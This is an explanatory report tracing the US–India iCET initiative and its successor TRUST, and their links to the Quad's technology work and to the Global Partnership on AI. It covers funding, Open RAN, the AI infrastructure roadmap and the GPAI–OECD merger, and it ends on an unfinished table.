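# The US–India technology initiative (iCET, later TRUST) and its relation to the Quad, the Global Partnership on AI and other US technology partnerships

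## What iCET and TRUST are

The US and Indian governments have run a bilateral initiative on advanced technology since 2022. It covers semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI), space, defence equipment and several other fields. They first called it the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). In February 2025 they renamed it TRUST, which stands for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology". Both countries also belong to two larger bodies that deal with some of the same technologies. The Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, has no treaty but has had a technology working group since 2021. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body for responsible AI, joined the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2024.

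### How iCET began and who ran it

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced iCET in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, while both were there for a Quad leaders' summit. It was a bilateral initiative in which Australia and Japan, the other Quad members, had no part. The White House's *Readout of President Biden’s Meeting with Prime Minister Modi of India* (2022) lists the launch among the results of a separate meeting between the two men that day and names "the National Security Councils of the two countries" as responsible for the work.

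The US and Indian national security councils managed iCET. Such councils coordinate foreign and security policy for a head of government and do not usually manage technology programmes. Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, call the arrangement "uncommon stewardship" and think it helped to clear bottlenecks. Different ministries handle export licences, research grants, defence purchases and space missions, and the councils could press all of them. The US State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs supported the councils.

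The two councils spent eight months settling the agenda, consulting companies, universities, start-ups and nearly every ministry and agency with a stake in technology (Bhandari, Singh and Chaudhuri, *India and the United States’ Good Bet*, 2023). The national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, held the first formal meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. The heads of NASA, the US National Science Foundation and the Indian Space Research Organisation attended, along with officials from the commerce, defence, telecommunications and electronics ministries. The day before, Sullivan and Doval had met more than 40 chief executives, university presidents and other invitees at a business roundtable.

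iCET had no secretariat, and in mid-2023 Bhandari and colleagues were still asking for a dedicated fund, which they thought could start at $5 million a year. The loose design let officials move quickly. It also made the initiative depend on a few committed people, a risk that Chaudhuri and Bhandari raised shortly before the US election of 2024.

### What the governments promised

After the first meeting the White House published a fact sheet with six headings: innovation, defence, semiconductors, space, scientific talent and telecommunications. It opens with a commitment that "shared democratic values and respect for universal human rights" should shape technology, wording close to the Quad's technology principles of 2021. AI comes only under innovation, where three promises bear on it:

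- The National Science Foundation and Indian science agencies would expand joint research in AI, quantum technologies and advanced wireless, under an arrangement they had just signed.
- The two countries would coordinate on common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and keep these in line with democratic values.
- The Biden administration would work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting high-performance computing technology and source code to India.

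During Modi's state visit to Washington in June 2023, India and the United States added a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technologies. In a joint statement quoted by Chaudhuri and Bhandari, Modi and Biden also promised to work together on "trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI", and the United States backed India as chair of GPAI.

Sullivan and Doval met again in New Delhi in June 2024. By then the list had grown to eight headings, including biotechnology, clean energy and critical minerals. The sums in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024) are modest for such a broad initiative. The largest is a little over $90 million from both governments over five years for a Global Challenges Institute that would link universities. The US aid agency gave $5 million towards an Indian trial of Open RAN (mobile network equipment with open interfaces that let operators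 mix suppliers), and the chip company Qualcomm added $9.4 million. Ten companies shared up to $1.2 million in seed money through INDUS-X, a network for defence start-ups that the two countries launched in 2023.

The AI section of that fact sheet contains little about AI. It also covers quantum technology and high-performance computing, and the first two of its four items don't mention AI. In the third, the governments look forward to the winners of a research competition. In the fourth, they welcome an Indian computing centre into a US-based information exchange and add that the administration "continues to work" with Congress on computing exports. That promise dated from January 2023 and was still unfulfilled more than sixteen months later. The promise on standards for trustworthy AI is missing. AI was more prominent on the defence side, where the US firm General Atomics and the Indian start-up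 114ai had jointly developed a product for tracking events across a battlefield.

### The Carnegie India assessment

Chaudhuri and Bhandari wrote their paper for Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, and published it in October 2024. They used the June 2023 joint statement as their template because it was the most detailed statement of intent, and checked it against later fact sheets, interviews and notes from closed meetings.

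They acknowledge that governments have a political motive to "pad" such statements and that several of the biggest agreements are older than iCET. They judged it impossible to work out what would have happened without iCET. They left out quantum computing, critical minerals and Open RAN. They had also hosted some of the meetings they were assessing, an approach they call "participant observation". Their record of events is therefore more useful than their overall verdict that iCET "is delivering".

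Their leading example is the chip assembly and test plant that the US memory-chip maker Micron began building in the Indian state of Gujarat in September 2023. The project was to cost $2.75 billion, of which Micron pledged up to $825 million. The Indian national and state governments were to cover the rest through incentives. India had extended its chip subsidies to assembly plants, and it settled a tax agreement with Micron in under six months, though comparable agreements can take six years. Micron also had reason to look beyond China, where a regulator had declared its products a security risk in May 2023. Chaudhuri and Bhandari concede that investments like this one "are not a direct result of the iCET", though they believe the initiative gave companies confidence. On the evidence they give, Indian subsidies and Chinese pressure explain the plant at least as well as the iCET does.

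The case for iCET is stronger on export controls. In March 2023 the two governments created a Strategic Trade Dialogue to address them, which the paper counts among the most consequential outcomes. Some Indian entrepreneurs then obtained US licences in three to four months, instead of the usual year or more. The evidence is mixed for India's purchase of 31 US drones, signed in October 2024. The deal went back to at least 2016, but the paper credits iCET with reviving it.

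The paper found little activity on AI beyond meetings between officials and outside experts. It also noted talk of "iCET fatigue" in some conversations about the initiative's future. Some people saw iCET's broad scope as a hindrance because the two countries had limited capacity to deliver on so many goals. Senior staff in the US Congress were also asking what more India could do. The paper added that a Trump administration might rebrand iCET because of its close association with Biden.

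### From iCET to TRUST

President Donald Trump and Modi launched TRUST in Washington on 13 February 2025, less than a month after Trump took office. Their joint statement, published in full in narendramodi.in's *India - U.S. Joint Statement* (2025), does not contain the name iCET. The Wire, an Indian news site, compared it with the last joint statement under Biden and found the aim of TRUST "strikingly similar" to that of iCET. The two initiatives cover largely the same subjects, but the work on those subjects changed.

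| Subject | iCET, fact sheet of June 2024 | TRUST, statement of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Joint research, a competition, looser rules for computing exports | A roadmap for large-scale US-origin AI infrastructure in India, and access to processors |
| Start-ups | INDUS-X, for defence | INDUS-X, plus INDUS Innovation for space, energy and other fields |
| Critical minerals | Joint investment abroad, research, a planned memorandum | Similar aims, plus a programme to recover minerals from heavy industry |
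| Medicines | A supply-chain consortium with South Korea, Japan and the European Commission | More Indian manufacturing of drug ingredients, including in the United States |
| Telecommunications | Open RAN trials, 5G and 6G research | A topic for joint research only |
| Suppliers | Trusted telecommunications products | "Verified technology vendors" across all fields |

India's government overstates how new TRUST is. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *US - India TRUST Initiative* presents critical minerals, biotechnology, energy and space as domains that TRUST added, but iCET had covered space from its first meeting and the other three by June 2024. Clean energy and climate were among the topics dropped. The Wire also noted that joint health programmes had disappeared from the wider statement. The promise on trustworthy AI, already missing in June 2024, did not return.

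AI became central to the initiative. *What is the India–United States TRUST Initiative?* (Chaudhuri, 2025) reports that, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers, placing India in the second and limiting the computing power it could import. Indian officials resented this after two years of talk about closer technology ties. The new plan offered access to chips for India and a market for US companies, and negotiators told Chaudhuri that the AI passage was one of the easier parts of the statement to agree on.

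### The AI infrastructure roadmap

Trump and Modi called the roadmap "a central pillar" of TRUST. Their governments were to write it with private industry by the end of 2025. It would identify obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting US-origin AI infrastructure in India, and set milestones. In April 2025, Chaudhuri reported that work had started and that people involved expected a text before Trump's planned trip to India for a Quad summit late that year.

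Neither government appears to have published the roadmap. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser calls it a flagship element of TRUST, but says only that milestones "were expected by end 2025" and links to no document. Carnegie India's *India-U.S. Emerging Technologies Working Group* includes a detailed timeline running to February 2026, which does not list the roadmap's publication. Officials may have a private draft. They were also working through a trade dispute that raised US tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 percent in August 2025.

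Companies invested without waiting for the roadmap. Carnegie India lists a $15 billion Google investment in an AI data hub, announced in October 2025, and $17.5 billion from Microsoft two months later. In February 2026 the two governments agreed to expand trade in graphics processors and data centre technology as part of an interim trade deal. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, by Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon, found that by October 2026 India, helped by a 20-year tax holiday, was building AI computing capacity faster than it could use it. India's tax and land policies had evidently dealt with some of the obstacles that the roadmap was meant to identify.

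### Who leads TRUST, and what it has produced

According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the two national security advisers still formally steer the initiative, but in April 2025 Chaudhuri heard talk of handing it to their deputies. People expected a formal launch once the US adviser could visit India, but a trip planned for that month had fallen through.

In 2026 other officials handled TRUST as well. In June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, met Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains. ANI's *US-India AI Partnership* (2026) lists TRUST and the Quad among the subjects they discussed. In September India's Foreign Secretary, Vikram Misri, discussed TRUST with US Under Secretary of State Allison Hooker in New York, according to IANS's *India, US discuss energy security,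 SRIA and civil nuclear cooperation* (2026). In October Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio’s India visit* (2026) reported that a team from the US National Security Council would probably travel to India "to revive tech ties". The word "revive" suggests that the security council channel had become inactive.

The year's most concrete result is a small one, the TRUST Fellowship, which the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, launched in Bengaluru in September. It pays US postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty to spend 12 months on joint projects with Indian institutions, in fields that include AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. Two Indian business figures, Kris Gopalakrishnan and Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, support it through an investment firm and a philanthropy, and the partners are the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Indian Institute of Science and the Manipal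 Academy of Higher Education. Prokerala's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026), the source for these details, does not give a budget, the number of places or any sum from either government. Bhandari and colleagues had already called for an iCET fellowship in 2023 and suggested philanthropists as the best source of money for iCET.

Other news that month was mostly about intentions. INDIA New England News' *US Calls India an ‘Extraordinary Opportunity’ for AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that the US government was "working with New Delhi" on AI cooperation. Gor posted on X about TRUST, undersea cables and digital connectivity, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi article *क्या है ट्रस्ट?* (2026).

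Cables, chips, minerals and AI are also on the agendas of other groups to which the United States or India belongs, and a common subject is weak evidence of a connection. Four questions make a stricter test for any pair of these arrangements:

1. Do they share members?
2. Do the same officials run them?
3. Do their texts refer to each other?
4. Do they share projects or money?

Two initiatives can share members without governments making any extra effort, since large countries belong to dozens of groups. Diplomats can add a cross-reference to a text in an afternoon. Joint projects and budgets are harder to arrange, so they are the strongest evidence that two initiatives are linked.

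## The Quad's technology agenda and the bilateral initiative

The Quad grew out of the relief effort after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Officials from the four countries met in May 2007, let the talks lapse for ten years and revived them in Manila in November 2017. Foreign ministers began meeting in 2019 and heads of government in 2021, according to *Quad* (2026), a briefing note from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The leaders added technology to the agenda at their first meeting, held by video on 12 March 2021, when they created the Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group. Biden and Modi announced iCET fourteen months later.

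### The working group and its documents

Digital Watch's *Australia, India, Japan, and USA create critical and emerging technology working group* lists five tasks that the leaders gave the group. The table shows them beside what the four governments later published or started. They are matched by subject because the Indian briefing note links only the Open RAN report to the working group by name.

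| Task set in March 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Write principles for technology design, development and use | Principles of September 2021 |
| Coordinate on technical standards | Standards principles of May 2023, and talks on AI and communications standards under a Standards Sub-Group |
| Encourage a wider choice of telecommunications suppliers | A memorandum on 5G suppliers and Open RAN, a security report on Open RAN in May 2023, and a network in Palau |
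| Watch trends in new technologies, including biotechnology | BioExplore, a $2 million project to study ecosystems with AI, planned in 2024 |
| Hold dialogues on supply chains | A memorandum on disruptions to chip supplies, finalised in 2024 |

The 2021 principles, which the Quad (2021) launched at a summit in Washington, are broad and contain no targets or deadlines. In them, the Quad opposes the use of technology for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression", asks suppliers to be trustworthy and transparent, and promises joint research and easier movement of skilled staff. In 2023 the Quad added principles on technical standards, which it describes as voluntary. Under these, industry should lead the writing of standards, affected parties should reach consensus, and nobody should use a standard to force a company to hand over technology. One line deals specifically with AI and favours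 diverse and inclusive data sets.

The Quad has also paid for some AI research. In 2023 its leaders announced AI-ENGAGE, a programme that applies AI, robotics and sensors to farming. At their next summit they offered at least $7.5 million for joint projects, and the four countries' science agencies signed a memorandum, according to narendramodi.in's *Fact Sheet* (2024). By May 2026 the Quad had announced awards of over $6 million for six international projects on topics such as crop yields and pests (Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet*, 2026). Under iCET, US and Indian science agencies had awarded nearly $5 million for research in fields that included machine learning. The governments did not connect the two programmes in the fact sheets announcing the awards.

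### Shared wording with iCET

The second paragraph of the White House's *Fact Sheet* on iCET (January 2023) comes almost word for word from the opening of the Quad's 2021 principles. The sentence on commitment to democratic values and human rights is the same in both, except that its subject in the *Fact Sheet* is "The United States and India". Both texts then promise "an open, accessible, and secure technology ecosystem, based on mutual trust and confidence". The *Fact Sheet* omits a sentence on problems such as climate change and pandemics, adds a clause about democratic institutions, and does not mention the Quad anywhere.

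Officials most likely reused the language because both governments had already approved it, so they did not need to negotiate it again. The Quad itself repeated it in the standards principles that May. The overlap shows that the two initiatives had a common outlook, and perhaps common drafters, but it is weak evidence that they worked together.

In the iCET fact sheet of June 2024, reproduced in *India and the United States Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024) by India's Ministry of External Affairs, Sullivan and Doval welcomed "ongoing cooperation with Australia and Japan through the Quad" in the same sentence as a new technology dialogue with South Korea. They presented none of the projects in the fact sheet as a Quad project.

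### Open RAN through both channels

Open RAN is a better test, because the United States and India worked on it bilaterally and in the Quad at the same time. A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's central systems. Operators have usually bought it as a package from one manufacturer, whose radios and processing units work only with each other. Open RAN sets common interfaces between these parts. The governments are interested partly for strategic reasons, since China's Huawei is one of the few companies that sell the whole package.

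The bilateral work focused on the two countries' own markets. In January 2023 the governments promised to help Open RAN spread in India. That June Biden and Modi launched one task force on Open RAN and another on 5G and 6G research, and promised trials and large deployments in both countries with US development finance (White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India*, 2023). Two industry groups, India's Bharat 6G Alliance and the US Next G Alliance, were to lead cooperation between companies. By September the two alliances had signed a memorandum, which Modi and Biden welcomed in a statement (GovInfo, 2023).

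In January 2024 the two governments released an Open RAN Acceleration Roadmap after India's top telecommunications official met the US deputy national security adviser, The Tribune reported. The 2024 US aid grant went to Qualcomm and another US company, Mavenir, for a trial with the Indian operator Bharti Airtel. Airtel and Mavenir have deployed 2,500 Open RAN sites in rural India, according to ORF Middle East, though it is unclear how much the governments contributed to this.

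The Quad directed its technology work toward countries outside the group. By September 2022, its members had a memorandum on 5G suppliers and Open RAN, which the United States and Australia cited that month in NTIA's *Joint Statement on 5G/Open RAN Information Sharing and Telecommunications Resilience and Security* (2022). In 2023, the Quad announced an Open RAN network in Palau, a small Pacific island state, as the first in the region. Its members had committed about $20 million to the network by September 2024.

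The Quad and iCET overlapped most in training, though the United States was providing money in both cases. Under iCET, the US aid agency funded an 18-month, $410,000 programme to bring Open RAN into Indian technical courses and link Indian institutions with the Asia Open RAN Academy in the Philippines. Three months later, the Quad leaders announced more support for the same academy. The United States planned to spend over $7 million on expanding it, including a training scheme in South Asia with Indian partners.

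Palau's choice of suppliers shows less overlap. The national operator, the Palau National Communications Corporation (PNCC, 2026), announced on 20 February 2026 that the Finnish company Nokia is supplying the central systems and radio network for the whole country. Three US companies have smaller roles. Dell provides servers and storage, LotusFlare the customer platform, and Groundhog the network monitoring software. No Indian company is on the operator's list of suppliers. The operator names the US Treasury, the US Interior Department and Australia's Department of Home Affairs as the sources of funding, and describes the project as "sponsored by member countries of the Quad".

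The network is also only a limited demonstration of mixing suppliers, because one company is providing all the radio equipment. The operator describes its method as "a pragmatic approach to Open RAN principles". In *Palau Selects Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers*, the US Trade and Development Agency, which paid for the feasibility study, nevertheless calls the network the first commercial deployment of Open RAN equipment in the Pacific Islands. The operator expects the network to be fully running by the end of March 2027 and has designed it so that other island states can use it too. ORF Middle East considers Palau a possible model for those states but finds that commercial adoption of Open RAN has stalled, despite at least 45 deployments and trials worldwide by mid-2025.

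### The report about the Quad and NATO

The claim that the two governments planned to extend iCET to the Quad and then to NATO seems to come from a Press Trust of India preview published the day before the first iCET meeting, *NSA Ajit Doval to hold crucial talks with top American leadership* (2023). The agency reported that the two countries would widen their cooperation in six areas step by step, first to the Quad, "then to NATO", and later to Europe and other regions. It gave no source for this and described officials on both sides as "tightlipped" about the details. Later in the article, it said more cautiously that progress under iCET would probably have a parallel in the Quad.

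The governments did not publicly adopt the plan. The fact sheet they issued the next day mentions neither the Quad nor NATO, and the June 2024 fact sheet's only reference to either is the line welcoming cooperation through the Quad. They brought in other partners for particular subjects, such as South Korea for the technology dialogue and a wider group for medicines. None of this extended iCET to the Quad, and there is no sign that it was extended to NATO.

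### The delayed summit

Quad leaders met in Wilmington, Delaware, on 21 September 2024 and agreed that India would host their 2025 summit. The four foreign ministers still expected that summit when they met in Washington in July 2025. The dispute over US tariffs then worsened, and the summit did not take place.

Trump declined to travel to India without a trade deal, according to *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi*, a South China Morning Post report in The Star. One analyst at the Stimson Center (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the downturn in relations "more than likely" prevented the summit, while the centre's assessment of Australia's position attributes the failure to tariffs and "other disputes". Tariffs were probably not the only obstacle, since the leaders did not meet until nine months after the interim trade deal of February 2026.

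Ministers kept the Quad going in the meantime, meeting in Washington in January and July 2025, in New Delhi on 26 May 2026 and in Atlanta on 31 October. IANS's *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026) described Atlanta as the third ministerial meeting of that year. Ministers could fit these meetings around other business. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, combined the New Delhi meeting with a bilateral visit, and he was already hosting the G20 foreign ministers in Atlanta.

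### The agenda in New Delhi

By May 2026 the Quad had organized its work under four pillars: maritime and transnational security, economic security and growth, critical and emerging technologies, and help in disasters and other emergencies. Climate change, which had its own section in the Wilmington fact sheet, was not one of the pillars.

The technology plans in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026) are mostly technical. Members would work together on 6G standards, hold a workshop on digital identity, and bring together officials and outside experts to discuss training for people who write standards. The ministers also welcomed Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda".

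Minerals received more attention. The Quad ministers announced a framework for investment in mining, processing and recycling, intended to mobilise up to $20 billion in public and private money. Two of them, Rubio and his Indian counterpart, S. Jaishankar, also signed a separate US–India framework on critical minerals.

### Atlanta, Manila and "Super Intelligence"

In Atlanta the ministers announced the Quad's largest sum for AI so far. They said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to trusted technology in the Indo-Pacific, partly through a new "SI Accelerator". Jha (2026) notes in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* that they did not specify each country's contribution or how they would distribute the money. India's share is therefore unknown. The ministers also planned to look for weak points in chip and AI supply chains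 before they cause disruption, and to choose priority countries for 5G, 6G and Open RAN projects.

The leaders finally met in Manila on 17 November 2026, for Trump's first Quad summit (Dasgupta, 2026, *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’*). They affirmed the importance of the Accelerator, which is intended to "coordinate and fund" AI access, deployment and technical assistance across the region, but added no money or timetable. The rest of the short *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) covers a business forum in early 2027, undersea cables, cybersecurity, counterterrorism and maritime surveillance.

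"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but according to a footnote in the Quad's texts, the term "refers to 'artificial intelligence'" in Australia, India and Japan. The ministers had still written "AI" in May. The footnote lets the United States use its preferred term while the other three keep theirs, though it does not define the term for the United States. The Accelerator is thus an aid programme for ordinary AI, and nothing in the Manila text suggests a project to build superhuman systems. The wording has already confused people. Deccan Chronicle's approving editorial *Fresh Impetus For Quad A Plus From Manila Summit* (2026) expanded "SI" as "Superior intelligence".

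Through the Accelerator, Quad members plan to help other Indo-Pacific countries get access to AI, whereas the AI roadmap in TRUST is about putting US-origin computing infrastructure in India. The Quad's New Delhi and Manila texts do not mention TRUST.

### Whether the working group still meets

There is no public evidence that the technology working group still meets under its old name. The New Delhi statement, the accompanying fact sheet and the Manila release do not mention it. The Indian briefing note, which covers events up to the end of June 2026, lists a December 2025 meeting of the Quad's counterterrorism working group but no meeting of the technology group. It mentions the technology group only in connection with the 2023 Open RAN report.

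The work has continued as one of the four pillars, and some of it closely follows the 2021 tasks, especially on standards and telecommunications suppliers. The governments have not announced that they closed the working group, and officials may still meet as one without publicity.

### Doubts about the Quad, and China's objections

Before Manila, many of the doubts about the Quad concerned the missing summit. Brahma Chellaney, an Indian international affairs analyst, warned in May 2026 that without one the Quad risked "losing its strategic coherence and punch". Rubio replied that the Quad was "a linchpin and a cornerstone of our global strategy". The administration's strategy documents fit Chellaney's view better. According to the Stimson Center, the US National Security Strategy mentions the Quad only in passing and the National Defense Strategy doesn't mention it at all.

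The Manila meeting addressed the complaint about the summit but little else. Business Standard's *Quad summit reassures India but leaves its strategic role uncertain* (2026) described the meeting as reassuring but said it had done little to change the Quad's limited place in US strategy.

The Quad has long had trouble keeping its promises. According to the Stimson Center, it promised 1.2 billion vaccine doses for the Indo-Pacific by the end of 2022 and delivered fewer than 800 million. The $20 billion for minerals is a target rather than committed money. The center attributes the Quad's limits to differences between the members that predate Trump, chiefly India's reluctance to join a tighter security grouping. It recommends that ministers review earlier promises before announcing new ones. The $85 million for AI would be a good candidate for review.

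But Akriti Vasudeva Kalyankar, one of the Stimson analysts, argues that a smaller agenda could help the Quad deliver, and cites a maritime information programme in India that began operating after years of delay. The Quad has also provided more than 2,000 infrastructure fellowships, and Palau's network is under construction. These results are useful but small compared with what the leaders have promised.

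China objects to the Quad's existence. It first dismissed the group as "sea foam", then accused it of NATO-like ambitions and of "stoking geopolitical rivalries", according to NDIA's *Quad Needs US Tech to Secure IndoPacific*. After the New Delhi meeting it criticised "exclusive cliques" and "bloc confrontation". Quad governments answer that they offer the region practical help and support its existing institutions. Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, spoke of giving countries "real choices". The four also avoid naming China. In Atlanta they condemned arbitrary export restrictions, a complaint Japan has made against Beijing, but *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that they "stopped short of calling out China".

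On technology, the Chinese complaint has some basis, because Quad governments do want fewer Chinese suppliers in the region's networks. The Quad's 2021 principles invite all nations to support them, but the US agency behind the Palau study presents the network as protection against "high-risk technology providers". Palau still chose a Finnish company for most of the equipment, which supports Wong's point about choice better than the idea of a closed bloc buying from its own members.

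## India's role in the Global Partnership on AI

The four Quad countries have also been members of GPAI since it was founded on 15 June 2020, nine months before the Quad created its technology working group. India and the United States were founding members, along with twelve other countries and the European Union, according to GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The founders agreed to support "responsible and human-centric" AI, in line with a recommendation that the OECD had adopted the year before. India does not belong to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, but through GPAI it could take part in work on the OECD's AI principles.

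### How GPAI works

GPAI brings governments together with researchers, companies, trade unions and civil society groups. *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists four expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. GPAI has since merged its experts with the OECD's to form a community of more than 500 members. Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo help these experts test and expand projects.

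On the government side there are three bodies, which *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a page on the OECD's AI site, describes:

- The Council is a meeting of ministers that sets the general direction.
- The Plenary includes every member and meets twice a year. It approves reports and the work programme, and admits new members.
- The Steering Group is a smaller set of countries and outside organisations that prepares proposals between meetings.

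None of these bodies can bind a government. The Plenary approves reports, guidance and databases, and the Council issues declarations. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block one.

Until 2024, a country served as incoming support chair, then as lead chair, then as outgoing support chair. The Plenary now picks a chair or two co-chairs each year.

### The New Delhi summit of December 2023

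Modi opened GPAI's summit in New Delhi on 12 December 2023, and ministers approved a declaration the next day. GPAI then had 28 member countries plus the European Union, which is why some press reports count 28 members and others 29.

India hosted the summit as incoming chair. Japan was lead chair for 2023, as the ministers note in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), and India led in 2024. Some accounts say that India was already in charge at the summit. Jain (2023), in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*, placed it "under India's presidency". The US government had been equally imprecise in June 2023, when it backed "India's leadership as Chair" half a year before India's term as lead chair began.

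In the declaration, ministers expressed concern about misinformation, unemployment, a lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values. They promised to work on safe and trustworthy AI "within our respective jurisdictions", which left regulation to each government.

India's own theme was access, and the ministers supported its intention to promote "collaborative AI" through projects that would give members fairer access to computing power, varied data sets, algorithms, software and test facilities. The commitment was weak because the declaration includes no named project, funding or shared facility.

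Ministers supported developing skills, infrastructure and risk management, "including among low and middle-income countries", and wanted more of those countries to join GPAI. They also made farming a new priority for the partnership.

India's junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, told reporters that a task force would work on principles for regulating AI over the following months. The small working group mentioned in GPAI's later documents had a different task, which was to decide GPAI's own future.

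### Why GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work

GPAI was about to lose its secretariat. The OECD housed it under an agreement with Canada and France that ended in December 2023, and talks on a replacement had failed. According to GPAI's concept note on the merger (2024), members extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May and came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or combine with the OECD's own AI work and keep the GPAI name.

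GPAI's Executive Council chose the second option in March. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object. At a meeting India hosted on 3 and 4 July, the ministers announced the merger in what GPAI (2024) calls the New Delhi Declaration.

Cost was another reason. The OECD already had a working party of governments on AI and a network of experts, so members were paying for two overlapping sets of meetings and staff. The concept note puts existing contributions to the GPAI secretariat at €54,000. After the merger, members outside the OECD would pay €20,000 a year, while OECD members would pay through the OECD's main budget.

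The most valuable part for India was the promise of "equal footing", which the concept note defines as "no distinctions or disparities between members". India got the same say as the United States over GPAI's work programme and new members. It could also take part in work that the OECD had previously run through its own working party, and its citizens were to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat.

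This equality is limited because GPAI follows OECD procedures and its budget is ultimately part of the overall OECD budget, on which India has no vote. The merger also did little for India's aim of including poorer countries. It added 16 countries, all of them OECD members, so the number of non-OECD countries, including India, stayed at six while the total rose from 28 to 44.

In the declaration of December 2023, ministers had committed themselves to GPAI's "independent and unique identity", but seven months later they placed it inside the OECD's system. India's Press Information Bureau (2024) presented the July consensus as a sign of Indian leadership. India did get the members to agree on a difficult question within six months, but they had to address it because the existing agreement was expiring.

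### Belgrade and the end of India's year

Serbia and Slovakia led the next ministerial meeting, in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024. In GPAI's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration* (2024), members confirmed that the merged body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They thanked India for online meetings that brought governments and experts together and made GPAI better known. India had set shared computing and data as the theme for its year, but neither this declaration nor the one from July reports a project of that kind.

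Members disagreed in Belgrade about whether to cite the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In July they had reaffirmed both that recommendation and the OECD's recommendation on AI, but the Belgrade text cites only the OECD's. According to the summary record (GPAI, 2025), which does not name the countries involved, someone suggested adding UNESCO's and the membership "was not fully aligned". The omission matters for a body that wants to attract developing countries, because far more of them belong to UNESCO than to the OECD.

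### GPAI in 2025 and 2026

GPAI had planned to hold its 2025 summit in Bratislava. In May Slovakia told other EU governments that ministers would meet there on 25 and 26 November and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). The event held that week was a forum run by Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD. STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025) describes it as a discussion of AI in education, and Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, says it included a "High-Level Summit on AI". The official list, *GPAI Declarations*, includes no declaration from Bratislava, and its latest entry is still Belgrade.

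India hosted GPAI's ministers again on 20 February 2026, this time with South Korea and Singapore as co-chairs. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary instead of a declaration. The co-chairs welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries and the European Union (GPAI, 2026). Both new members are high-income countries, so GPAI has made little progress on its promise to recruit poorer ones.

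Most of the projects in the summary involve research and information:

- a database of national AI policies, and new data on computing capacity and investment
- a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process
- a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit, written with countries both inside and outside GPAI
- studies of AI in farming and of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision

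Some of this work has appeared. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published in September under the GPAI label, uses interviews with organisations in several regions to examine how they deploy and govern agents. In December the OECD's AI site published *Governing agentic AI*, an article on early findings from the second version of the reporting scheme. Farming and computing remain from India's 2023 agenda, though GPAI is now measuring how much computing capacity countries have rather than sharing it.

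The United States is still listed as a member and helps fund GPAI through the OECD's main budget. It is harder to tell how active it has been under Trump. Stephan Lang headed the US delegation in Belgrade in the last weeks of the Biden administration, but the 2026 summary does not list the delegations. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, was in New Delhi that week for the larger AI summit. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes the US position there as a shift from diplomacy towards industrial policy and commercial partnerships. GPAI works by consensus on reports and voluntary guidance, which does not fit that approach especially well.

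### GPAI's declarations and the AI Impact Summit

The GPAI meeting of February 2026 was separate from the India AI Impact Summit, although both took place at the same New Delhi convention centre in the same week. The summit belongs to a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, continued in Seoul and Paris, and has no permanent membership. In their July 2024 declaration, GPAI's ministers listed the summits held by then among initiatives from "other international fora".

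GPAI's ministers met in a closed session on the morning of 20 February. NDTV's *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Day 5 Live Updates* (2026) listed it separately from the leaders' declaration that the summit was due to adopt that day. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* counts 88 countries supporting the summit's declaration, almost twice GPAI's membership. India has therefore hosted three AI declarations in just over two years, two of them GPAI's.

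| Declaration | Forum | Who agreed to it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
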